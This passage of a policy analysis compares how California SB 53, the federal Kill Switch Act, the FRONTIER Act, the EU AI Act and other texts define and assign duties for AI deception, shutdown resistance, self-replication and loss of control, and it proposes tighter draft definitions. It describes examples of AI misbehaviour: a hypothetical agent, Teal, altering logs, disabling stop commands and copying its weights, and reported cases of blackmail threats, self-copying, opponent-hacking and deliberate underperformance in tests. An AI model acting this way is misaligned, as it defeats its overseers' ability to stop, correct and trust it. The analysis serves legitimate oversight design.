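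California's harm threshold is also hard to apply. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, including the model evading the control of its developer or user. On a broad reading, any model that successfully subverts monitoring has shown a greater risk of evading control, so the threshold excludes few cases. On a narrow reading, someone must show how the particular deception could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, and few cases would qualify.

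Wexcombe, the fictional developer whose monitor missed a log that its agent Teal had altered, would probably take the narrow reading of SB 53, decide that one altered log did not increase catastrophic risk, and report nothing. Under the Kill Switch Act, it would have to report the incident if Teal concealed its action from the monitor, however small the consequences. Wexcombe could still argue that Teal hid nothing and that the monitor was simply ineffective.

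### Which tests the carve-outs exclude

Exemptions for testing exist because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and having to report each successful attempt would discourage them.

The federal Kill Switch Act excludes everything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, but does not define "other structured testing". California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. If a model tampers with its logs during an ordinary coding test, the Kill Switch Act's exclusion applies, but SB 53's does not, because nobody designed the test to provoke tampering.

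The Kill Switch Act's definition covers concealing capabilities, but its broader exclusion for structured testing would remove nearly all such cases. A model is most likely to conceal a capability while someone is measuring it, as in the experiments where models scored lower after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. Measuring a capability is structured testing, so the bill would exclude that concealment. Under California's wording, deliberate underperformance in an ordinary capability test could still count.

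Neither carve-out clearly covers a model that breaks out of a test and harms a real system. The developer could argue that the whole episode was part of "other structured testing", and the government could reply that the environment was no longer controlled. The bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming, which weakens that reply.

The carve-out for tests in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act covers only deception. This makes little difference under SB 53, the California law, which counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act does not require such harm, so a model that escaped its controls in a laboratory exercise might count as an incident even if the exercise went as planned.

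### Shutdown resistance

Only the Kill Switch Act refers directly to shutdown in its definition of an incident, and it does so in three overlapping ways. One clause covers "sabotage of, or interference with" a lawful instruction to shut down a system. Another covers concealment from a shutdown mechanism. The third reference is in the definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That definition includes subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

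The sabotage clause doesn't specify who does the sabotaging, so it would cover an employee who unplugged the shutdown controls or a hacker who blocked the command, as well as a model that did either. This helps an emergency agency, which needs to know when a system cannot be stopped, whatever the reason. But a count of these incidents would be a poor measure of misalignment, because it would mix human and machine causes.

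"Sabotage" implies intention, but "interference" might include a software fault that delayed the shutdown command. The clause also requires an instruction, so it would not cover a model that weakened the off switch before anyone tried to use it. That model would fall under the loss-of-control clause, and the government would have to show that the model was pursuing an unintended goal.

The bill requires the instruction to be "lawful", which is different from being authorised. A junior employee with no authority over a system commits no crime by typing a command to stop it. The bill does not settle whether a model that ignores that command has interfered with a lawful instruction.

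SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act deal with shutdown only through the phrase "loss of control", which neither defines. A developer could reasonably read the phrase to mean that nobody can stop the model, that the model once ignored a command, or that staff briefly lost track of what the model was doing.

### Self-replication and the missing injury

The red-lines campaigns state the rule against self-copying more directly than any of these legal texts. The IDAIS statement opposes systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, lists a ban on systems that can replicate without explicit human authorisation as an example.

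SB 53 and the two House bills instead define incidents involving the model's weights. The Kill Switch Act's examples of loss of control include a system "attaining without such authorization access to the model weights". To copy itself after gaining access, the model would still have to move the weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them and start the program there. Covering access therefore gives overseers time to act, though the government must again show an unintended goal.

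SB 53 refers to unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and to their unauthorised modification or exfiltration (removal from the developer's systems). Like the sabotage clause, this wording covers any culprit, including a spy, a thief, a disgruntled employee or the model itself. In California, however, the event counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The legislature added limits of this kind late. In its September 2025 analysis, the California committee listed the changes made since it first approved the bill and attributed them to opposition concerns. One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Under the amended text, weight theft and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and reduced the maximum civil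 penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Because of this limit, the reporting duty begins too late to warn anyone of the first injury. If a model copied its weights to an outside server and staff found the copy an hour later, SB 53 would normally require no report, since nobody was hurt. The deception clause might require one if the model had also deceived the developer. If nobody found the copy and it later contributed to someone's death, the developer would have 15 days after discovering the incident to report it. The 24-hour rule would not cover a theft without an injury either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and such a theft is not one.

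The FRONTIER Act restores the earlier warning. It lists unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights, and "loss of control of such model", with no injury required. However, the Act does not define "loss of control", which could cover a stalled program or an escaped one, so an inspector would find it harder to check than an injury. Companies would either report many trivial events or decide privately which ones mattered. Theft of weights is easier to establish, because access logs can usually show whether someone copied a file without permission.

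The California committee gave four examples of models evading human oversight in tests: GPT-4's lie to the worker, a model that copied its code to the computer where its replacement was to be installed, chess-playing models that hacked their opponents, and a Claude model that threatened to blackmail an engineer. None of them fits the bill's definition easily, even leaving aside the exception for tests. Nobody was injured, and only the self-copying model would come close to meeting the deception clause, if it had also misled its developer.

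### Banning an ability

Of these bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a red line. In early September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described a ban that would cover systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The sponsors introduced the bill later that month with a definition that does not depend on shutdown. It covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

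*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a new federal agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands". The sponsors' later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists the same task. By these accounts, a developer whose model could subvert shutdown would have to remove that ability under supervision. The permanent ban would apply only if the model also met the definition of superintelligence.

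Accounts of the bill differ on deception and self-modification. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan reports that self-modification is a warning sign in the sponsors' section-by-section summary. If the capacity to deceive humans were enough to ban a system, the bill would ban almost every chatbot on the market, because GPT-4 already had that capacity.

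One strong argument for banning an ability is that a penalty would be useless after a system had disempowered humanity, so legislators have to act on what the system could do. The argument is weaker for shutdown resistance, because a model that delays one command for ten minutes usually leaves its overseers time to respond.

It is difficult to prove that a model has an ability. Whether a model can subvert a shutdown depends on the systems it can reach and how well the developer has protected them, so the same model might be able to do it at one company but not at another. The one-page summary extends the ban to systems that "can easily be modified" to exhibit the forbidden cognitive performance, which requires judging versions that nobody has built.

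An exemption for tests would also make no sense in a law that bans an ability, because tests are the main evidence that the ability exists. With penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals, developers would have a much stronger incentive not to look for the ability than under a reporting duty. Such a law would need outside testers whom the developer could not refuse. The bill does provide for an agency that would monitor systems throughout their life. It may never become law, because it is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

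### Three hard cases

Suppose Teal misreads an ambiguous test result and tells Wexcombe's staff that its code works when it doesn't. This is probably not an incident under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because an honest mistake is not a technique for subverting controls. It probably isn't "concealment" under the Kill Switch Act either. But the first section's sample ban on causing false beliefs could make Wexcombe liable.

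Legal wording that implies intention therefore exempts honest mistakes, but only if someone can tell them from deception. Investigators could check whether the failing result was clear in the material Teal had processed, whether its mistakes always made its work look better, and whether it made fewer of them when staff were visibly watching. They would usually need more than one false report to decide, though fifty might be enough.

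In the second case, a hospital is using Teal to move its patient database. An engineer tells Teal not to stop halfway, because a half-finished move would lose records. Ten minutes later a manager orders it to shut down. Teal finishes the move, which takes another four minutes, and then stops.

The hospital would regard this as sensible or alarming depending on why the manager gave the order. Under the Kill Switch Act, the four-minute delay might be interference with a lawful instruction. It might also fit the loss-of-control example about acting contrary to an instruction in a high-stakes context. Wexcombe could answer that no loss of control occurred because the operator intended the goal Teal was pursuing. The clause refers to the instruction of the "developer or operator". If Wexcombe had trained Teal to finish such moves and the hospital told it to stop, Teal would act contrary to one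 of them whatever it did. Under the FRONTIER Act, Wexcombe would decide whether a four-minute delay was a loss of control. Under SB 53, the question would arise only if a patient were hurt.

In the third case, Wexcombe's staff tell Teal to back up a server to a storage company's computers, and the server holds Teal's own weights. If the staff knew this, the copy is authorised, and none of the texts treats it as an incident. If they had forgotten the weights were there, Teal had permission for the task but perhaps not for that file. The IDAIS statement calls for explicit human approval, which a general instruction to back up everything may not provide. An auditor could determine whether copying the weights was authorised only if Wexcombe had recorded what it approved.

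### Tighter definitions

The drafts below are the author's own. They use facts that an auditor could find in records instead of the model's intention, and they are meant to trigger a report, not a penalty.

This draft defines a deception incident as one in which a frontier model gives its developer, an operator, an auditor or a regulator a false account of its own actions, access or abilities. The error must be one that could change a decision about the model's release or oversight, and records must show that the model had already processed information contradicting the account.

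This version covers false statements to people as well as to monitors, and it doesn't require proof of a link to mass deaths. It excludes Teal's honest misreading if the result was ambiguous. But it would include a careless mistake in Teal's summary after Teal had processed a clear failure message. That is tolerable when the consequence is a report, but a large fine for such a mistake would be harsh.

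The draft does not cover deception by omission or by selective truths, since neither involves a false account. It also misses most deliberate underperformance, because records rarely show that a model could have done better. Its largest weakness is that a developer that keeps few records would have few incidents to count. The definition therefore works only alongside a duty to keep logs and let auditors sample them.

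Under this draft definition, a shutdown incident occurs when a frontier model, without recorded authorisation, disables or alters the means of stopping it, or when it takes any step that delays or reverses a stop command given through the designated channel by a person on the developer's written list. Steps in a stopping procedure that the developer recorded beforehand do not count.

The written list determines whose command prevails. In the hospital case, the four-minute delay would be an incident unless Wexcombe had recorded in advance that Teal should finish a database move before stopping. The draft also covers a model that weakens the off switch before anyone uses it, and does not require anyone to identify the model's goal.

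The definition leaves out stop requests that ordinary users type into a chat window, which may be the most common kind. It also doesn't cover a model that persuades its operators not to press the button. Developers could game it by keeping the list very short or by recording stopping procedures that take hours. A regulator would therefore need to review both, which brings back some of the judgement the draft was meant to remove.

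> Under this draft definition, a replication incident occurs when a frontier model causes, or attempts to cause, its weights or a running copy of itself to be placed on a computer that the developer did not approve beforehand in a record naming the computer and the purpose.

An incident need not cause injury, and an attempt counts, so the developer would have to report it while someone could still act. The backup would be an incident if Wexcombe had not listed the storage company's computers as an approved location for the weights. An auditor could check this by comparing the approved list with network records.

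This draft does not cover the IDAIS concern about a model that builds a new system of similar ability, because the new system would not be a copy. It also does not cover extra copies that a model starts on approved computers, although thousands of them could be dangerous. Theft by humans would need a separate clause, which would at least let statistics separate theft from self-replication. The draft cannot work for models with published weights, because anyone can run a copy on a computer unknown to the developer.

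All three drafts need a test carve-out that does not depend on what a test was designed to elicit.

> *Draft clause on tests*
>
> Behaviour during a test does not count as an incident if the developer recorded the test's scope before the test began and the behaviour had no effect outside the test environment.

This would exclude behavior that testers deliberately provoked but include cases where a model broke out of its test. The regulator would receive no reports of deception that stayed inside the laboratory, where developers may find most of it. A separate duty to publish test results would have to supply that information, covering ordinary coding and capability tests as well as tests designed to provoke deception.

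## Who a ban on AI behaviour binds

Defining shutdown resistance well does not settle who has to obey the rule. "No AI system shall resist shutdown" gives an order to AI systems, which a court cannot fine or imprison. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues observe in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that modern legal systems ultimately aim their commands at human beings. A company has duties, but the law regulates it through the people who act for it. Animals can act but cannot break the law, and a New York court held in 2014 that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. A legislature therefore has to decide which person or company must answer for the AI system and what that person or company must do.

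### Five duties that could replace the ban

A ban on shutdown resistance can become at least five different duties on a developer. A prosecutor, or a regulator seeking a civil penalty, would have to prove something different under each.

| Duty on the developer | What the government must prove | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Do not release a model that resists shutdown | The company released the model, and the released version resists shutdown | The behaviour appeared only after a customer changed the model |
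| Prevent the model from resisting shutdown | The model resisted, and the company was responsible for that model | The event does not fit the definition |
| Take reasonable care to prevent resistance | The company omitted a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken | The company took the usual precautions, or could not have foreseen the behaviour |
| Report any resistance | Resistance occurred, the company knew, and the deadline passed | The company did not know |
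| Keep the ability to stop the model | On a given date, the company could not stop it | The law does not cover the company, or the company repaired a minor defect in time |

Suppose an engineer at one of Wexcombe's customers tells Teal, Wexcombe's coding agent, to stop a job. Teal disables the stop command and works for another hour. Under the duty to prevent resistance, the log of that hour may be all the evidence the government needs to prove a breach.

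Under the ban on release, the government also has to show that the version Wexcombe released tends to do this, which is hard if the behaviour is rare. If Teal does it once in 10,000 jobs, a regulator who repeats the job 1,000 times has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. The regulator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance, and that assumes Teal behaves the same way for the regulator as for the customer.

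Under the duty of care, the evidence would be Wexcombe's test plans and monitoring records, and under the reporting duty, the messages showing when staff found out. The duty to remain able to stop Teal would probably not be at issue, because the customer's stop command failed and nobody at Wexcombe tried to cut Teal off.

Legislators have tried versions of the duty of care and the duty to prevent. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes as certain outcomes causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages for critical harms that a breach caused, so a model that resisted shutdown without causing harm would not have led to damages.

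A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties, meaning they would pay no matter how careful they were. The liability would apply only to conduct that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult did it. An employee who ignores an order to stop work usually commits none of these, so the bill would cover a model that resists shutdown only if the model also did something else unlawful.

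### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, a list of banned practices, shows how a legislature can ban a kind of AI system by banning what people do with it, though it does not mention shutdown resistance. The bans apply to those who place a system on the market, put it into service or use it. The Act calls a developer a "provider" and a professional user a "deployer".

One of the bans covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, with the "objective or effect" of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator can rely on either the company's plans or the system's effect on people. Because the effect is enough, the regulator need not prove intention, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. It must still prove the distortion and the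 harm, or its likelihood. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

An equivalent rule on shutdown might ban the release or use of a model that has the objective or effect of preventing its overseers from stopping it. An investigator would not need to work out what the model intended, which is a large advantage over the definitions in the American bills. But an ordinary software fault that froze the stop button would also be a breach. A harm condition like the one in Article 5 would exclude trivial faults, but also some early warnings.

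In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026 and extend to providers of general-purpose generative AI that lack reasonable safeguards, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider is in breach if the system is intended to generate such material, or if its design makes the material reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate technical safety measures. A deployer is in breach only if it uses the system specifically to make such material.

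The safety measures give a careful provider a defence, which moves the ban closer to a duty of care. The word "reproducible" suits image generators, because an inspector can enter the same prompts and see what comes out. It suits alignment less well, because a model that resists shutdown only when it does not recognise that it is being tested would behave properly for the inspector, and its developer could argue that the behaviour was not reproducible.

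### A duty to keep the off switch working

The AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives places its main duty on the company's equipment and procedures. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule within 90 days that requires covered companies to maintain a technical ability to:

- stop inference, meaning the running of a model to produce output;
- end users' access to the model;
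- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk; and
- shut the model down.

A company must be able to cut off its model from outside, whether or not the model has ever resisted anything. This also makes resistance less dangerous, because staff do not need the model's cooperation to cut it off.

An inspector could test the duty with a drill by choosing a moment, telling the company to stop a running copy of the model, and timing how long it takes. If the switch works from outside the model, for example by cutting the servers' power, a model that behaves better under test could not distort the result. The drill would provide little evidence about copies on computers the company does not control, or about a model that could tamper with the switch later. Some drills should come without warning, because a company could prepare for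 an announced one by putting its best engineers on duty.

The bill does not require drills, but the Secretary could include them in the binding rule or in the voluntary shutdown standards, which the Secretary would have to publish within 180 days. The Secretary would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, and milder measures such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. A hospital that relied on the model might need a backup even during a drill.

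The Secretary would have to give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing the bill's daily fines of up to $2 million, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The company would also have an unusually generous defence, because a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovery. A company that finds a broken switch in its own drills can therefore repair it without a fine, but a company that never runs drills could use the same defence when the government finds the fault. The exemption covers the whole section, so a company might try to use it after failing to carry out an emergency order.

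The bill requires an audit only after such an order. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary could use subpoena powers to investigate earlier but would not have to check a switch before an emergency, so the government might not learn that a switch doesn't work until it needs the company to use it.

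### Developers, deployers and users

The duties discussed so far fall on the developer, but several companies may contribute to one model's behaviour. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which a developer trains a model, a deployer adapts it and a user puts it to work. (Their "user" is roughly what the EU AI Act calls a deployer.) The developer knows many of the model's faults but not how customers will use it. The deployer is often smaller and less technically capable, but it makes the changes closest to where harm occurs. The user knows the task but may never hear of faults that the developer found. Some faults arise only when two companies' components interact, so nobody could have found them before the components were combined.

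Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but give the other parties duties that match their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In practice, this division of responsibility depends on how the model reaches the user.

**Fine-tuned models.** Suppose a deployer fine-tunes Teal, training it further on the deployer's own data, and the new version starts ignoring stop commands. Wexcombe can truthfully say that the version it released did not do this. The EU's new imagery ban addresses a similar problem by holding providers responsible for foreseeable results that users can reproduce "without significant technical modification" (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Lawyers will argue over "significant", since a small amount of training may undo a safeguard. A shutdown statute could instead require whoever modified the model to retest it, and the original developer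 to tell them about the faults it knows of.

A developer that publishes its weights cannot stop the copies other people run. The Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it operates the technology, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that only published weights would therefore be exempt, while a cloud company that earned enough by hosting the same model could be covered even though it did not train it. This puts the duty on a company that can carry it out, but no one is required to be able to stop copies on private computers. The Secretary could change the definition, but the publisher still could not control those copies, so any duty on it has to apply before publication.

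**Agents that a customer runs.** Reed and colleagues note that the user of an agent sets the goal while the agent chooses the means, so the agent's actions can surprise everyone. If Wexcombe hosts Teal, it can cut off Teal's access to the model. But a program Teal has already started on the customer's server may keep running, and only the customer can stop it. Each company therefore needs its own stop control. If they shared a single duty, the customer could blame a fault in Teal, and Wexcombe could blame the customer for giving Teal too much access.

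### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI statutes should apply to companies based on the characteristics of the company rather than those of any one model. For example, a statute might cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Many proposals instead cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, though it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

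Covering companies would also remove the need to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Wexcombe's duty would apply to every version of Teal, to groups of small models working together, and to models it used only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could disclose at regular intervals any dangerous new tendency it has found in the models it trains, stores or deploys. It could also be required to disclose certain major decisions between those dates.

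Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already handle this in other fields, for example with tests of common control in banking, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They also consider the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, which the statute would not cover, and admit they have no very good answer. For the same reason, the statute would not cover a small deployer that fine-tuned Teal until it ignored stop commands.

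Their argument is more about whom a law covers than what it requires. Even when a statute covers Wexcombe, a choice among the five duties remains. Most of the requirements they mention, such as disclosure, a chief risk officer and outside auditors, are process duties. The Kill Switch Act combines both kinds of coverage, using a company's revenue as well as the cost of the computing power behind its technology.

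### Designing AI agents to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should place duties directly on AI agents. An agent would be a "legal actor" without rights, and its developer would have to design it to refuse illegal actions even when its principal ordered them. They imagine a knife that could tell when someone was about to commit murder with it and could withdraw its blade. They argue that the law could reasonably require such a knife to do so.

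One objection is that many legal duties depend on a mental state, such as intent, which an AI system may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is arguably, at least in large part, a disposition to act towards some end, which an AI system can have without feelings. They add that courts could adopt whichever way of attributing mental states best protects society, without settling whether an AI system really has them.

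The proposal still depends on duties for people. These could include a developer's duty to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law, and strict liability for anyone who deploys an agent that breaks it. For some government uses, O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to reach a minimum score on a law-following test before deployment. They are less certain what private companies should have to do before deploying agents.

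Existing law would not make a law-following agent obey every stop command, because humans can usually ignore one legally. A legislature would have to enact such a duty. A rule such as "No AI system shall resist shutdown" would then give developers a useful requirement to train and test against, even though any penalty would fall on a person or company.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that laws written for humans may overlook conduct that is harmless from one person but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. Participants at a 2025 workshop on law-following AI questioned how strictly an agent should obey the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that automated obedience could make rarely enforced rules apply all the time, which legislators may never have wanted. Someone must also decide whether the agent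 should follow a law's literal words or its purpose.

A model misaligned enough to disable its stop command may also disregard a law against doing so, and may hide its willingness to do so during testing. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default and that lawless behaviour may be hard to detect after deployment. Their proposal could give a well-aligned agent clearer limits, but it relies on the same training and testing methods that regulators are unsure about.

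### Fault standards and the willingness to test

The statute must also define how much fault the government has to prove, whichever company has the duty. The standard of fault affects how closely a developer will examine its own model.

Strict liability is the easiest standard to enforce, and its effect on testing depends on what triggers it. If Wexcombe must pay whenever Teal's shutdown resistance injures somebody, it is liable whether or not it tested, so a test that helps it prevent injuries saves money. If it must pay whenever Teal resists, including in a laboratory, its own test report becomes evidence against it, as in the earlier example where not knowing about the resistance cost Wexcombe less than testing thoroughly.

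Insurance may weaken strict liability. The workshop participants who doubted that liability would work noted that insured developers have a reason to be safer only if insurers price the risk accurately or help to reduce it, which insurers do not seem to have done for cybersecurity. Liability also does little to deter a company that cannot pay for the damage.

Liability for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, encourages at least some testing, because a company that does not test for shutdown resistance when other developers do will look careless. But a developer that tests more thoroughly than its competitors may find a fault that it could otherwise have called unforeseeable, which would make releasing the model harder to defend. Its safest legal course may therefore be to run only the usual tests.

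The usual tests of reasonable care may not work well here. According to the workshop proceedings, jurors tend to give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. With so few frontier developers, a handful of competitors could set a low standard for one another. One scholarly proposal would instead call an AI system unreasonable if its injury rate in an activity exceeds the combined rate for humans and AI systems. That might work for driving, but there is no comparable human rate for shutdown resistance. It should be getting harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour, since researchers have published experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight.

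A knowledge standard discourages testing most, because a company that never tests can say that it did not know how its AI behaved. Courts sometimes treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, but the government would have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate. One of the sample duties from O'Keefe and colleagues uses this standard. It would make it a violation to "knowingly possess" an agent that does not follow the law, with exceptions still to be listed. Those exceptions would need to cover safety research, because a laboratory that studies a misaligned model knowingly possesses one.

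An AI agent's records make it harder to define what a company knows. A company can be held to know what its employees know, but it is unclear whether Wexcombe knows that a stop command is broken when the only record is in Teal's log. If that record legally counted as Wexcombe's knowledge, the company would have a reason to read its logs, but also a reason to keep fewer of them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly warn that a statute covering only models with dangerous properties would give developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating those properties, whatever fault standard it used. Their company-based trigger removes this incentive because the law covers a company based on its spending, before the company tests anything.

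A knowledge standard is easier to justify for customers, who can rarely test a model properly. The EU's new imagery ban similarly applies to deployers only when the use is deliberate. Strict liability suits the off switch, since the developer controls it and can test it cheaply. For the model's behaviour, a duty of care would work better if the law set a minimum level of testing, so that what counts as reasonable did not depend on what competitors usually do.

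## Documented assessments and capability-triggered duties in law

Most frontier AI laws require a developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, but do not set a minimum level of testing. The laws differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company must judge if the plan is good enough.

### Six texts and their status

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check |
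|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed, with audits from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Published July 2025, voluntary | EU AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill of July 2026, under revision | Annual compliance audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
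| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Circulated in October 2026, under revision | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |

The date for New York comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, which the legal news site Mondaq published in April 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits.

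The EU's code covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models.

The U.S. House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July 2026. Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a revised version, and she may proceed without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). She had not released the new text by late November, so the July bill is still the only full version. The July bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before 3 January 2027, when the next Congress convenes with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

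Anthropic confirmed its draft AI safety bill on 16 October. Four days later, the company promised to revise it after a backlash from AI safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft translates the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, into legal language.

Either federal bill could displace the state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the bill targets. Trahan's revision would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

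### From the framework to the public report

SB 53 is the best guide to the sequence of duties, because the other American texts borrow from it. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), lists ten subjects that a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must cover in its frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, so a company that honestly described a weak approach would meet that requirement.

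The developer first describes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute does not name any capability, and it contains no duty like the first section's example of securing a model's weights within 14 days of finding that the model can copy itself. Such a trigger exists in California only if the developer writes one into its framework, and the law then requires the developer to follow it.

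The EU code gives developers more discretion than a fixed statutory list would, but signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover how it assesses models against its thresholds, applies safeguards based on the results, and uses third parties to check both. The FRONTIER Act's list of nine subjects has no separate item for applying safeguards, although the bill defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. Anthropic's June framework is more specific about what to test, and would require developers to test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

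SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards for adequacy when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't forbid release if the review finds the safeguards inadequate. The EU code is stricter on this point because signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, although they write the criteria for that judgement themselves.

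A large developer in California must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require the developer to send the unredacted version to the Commerce Department. This would help an auditor more than any other publication rule, because someone outside the company could compare the two versions.

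Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a separate report summarizing their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The FRONTIER Act contains almost the same rule, but the Commerce Department would have to agree to any other schedule.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also treat false statements differently. SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies wherever the developer makes them, and it also covers statements about compliance with the framework. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers only what a developer "knowingly" misstates in its transparency report, so it would not cover a misleading sentence in the framework itself.

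### Alignment appears mainly as loss of control

The American texts require a developer to assess catastrophic risk, but none requires it to find out whether its model is aligned. A model evading human control counts as a catastrophic risk only if the harm could reach the scale that SB 53 sets for deaths, injuries or damage.

The thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also concern a model's capabilities, whereas misalignment is largely a matter of what a model tends to do. If Wexcombe's agent Teal is able to falsify a log, a capability threshold treats it the same whether it does so often or never.

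SB 53 comes closest to alignment in its last item, which requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A developer would therefore have to consider whether its own research agents might get around its monitors. The FRONTIER Act's list does not include this language, though the Commerce Department could add something similar through its minimum requirements. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision would also require disclosure and audits when a developer lets AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. A misaligned model could do particular harm in that process by passing its faults to its successors.

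The EU code goes furthest, naming loss of control as a risk that every signatory must assess. It describes this risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment with human intent, deception and self-replication among the possible sources. Evaluations under the code cover both a model's capabilities and its propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways.

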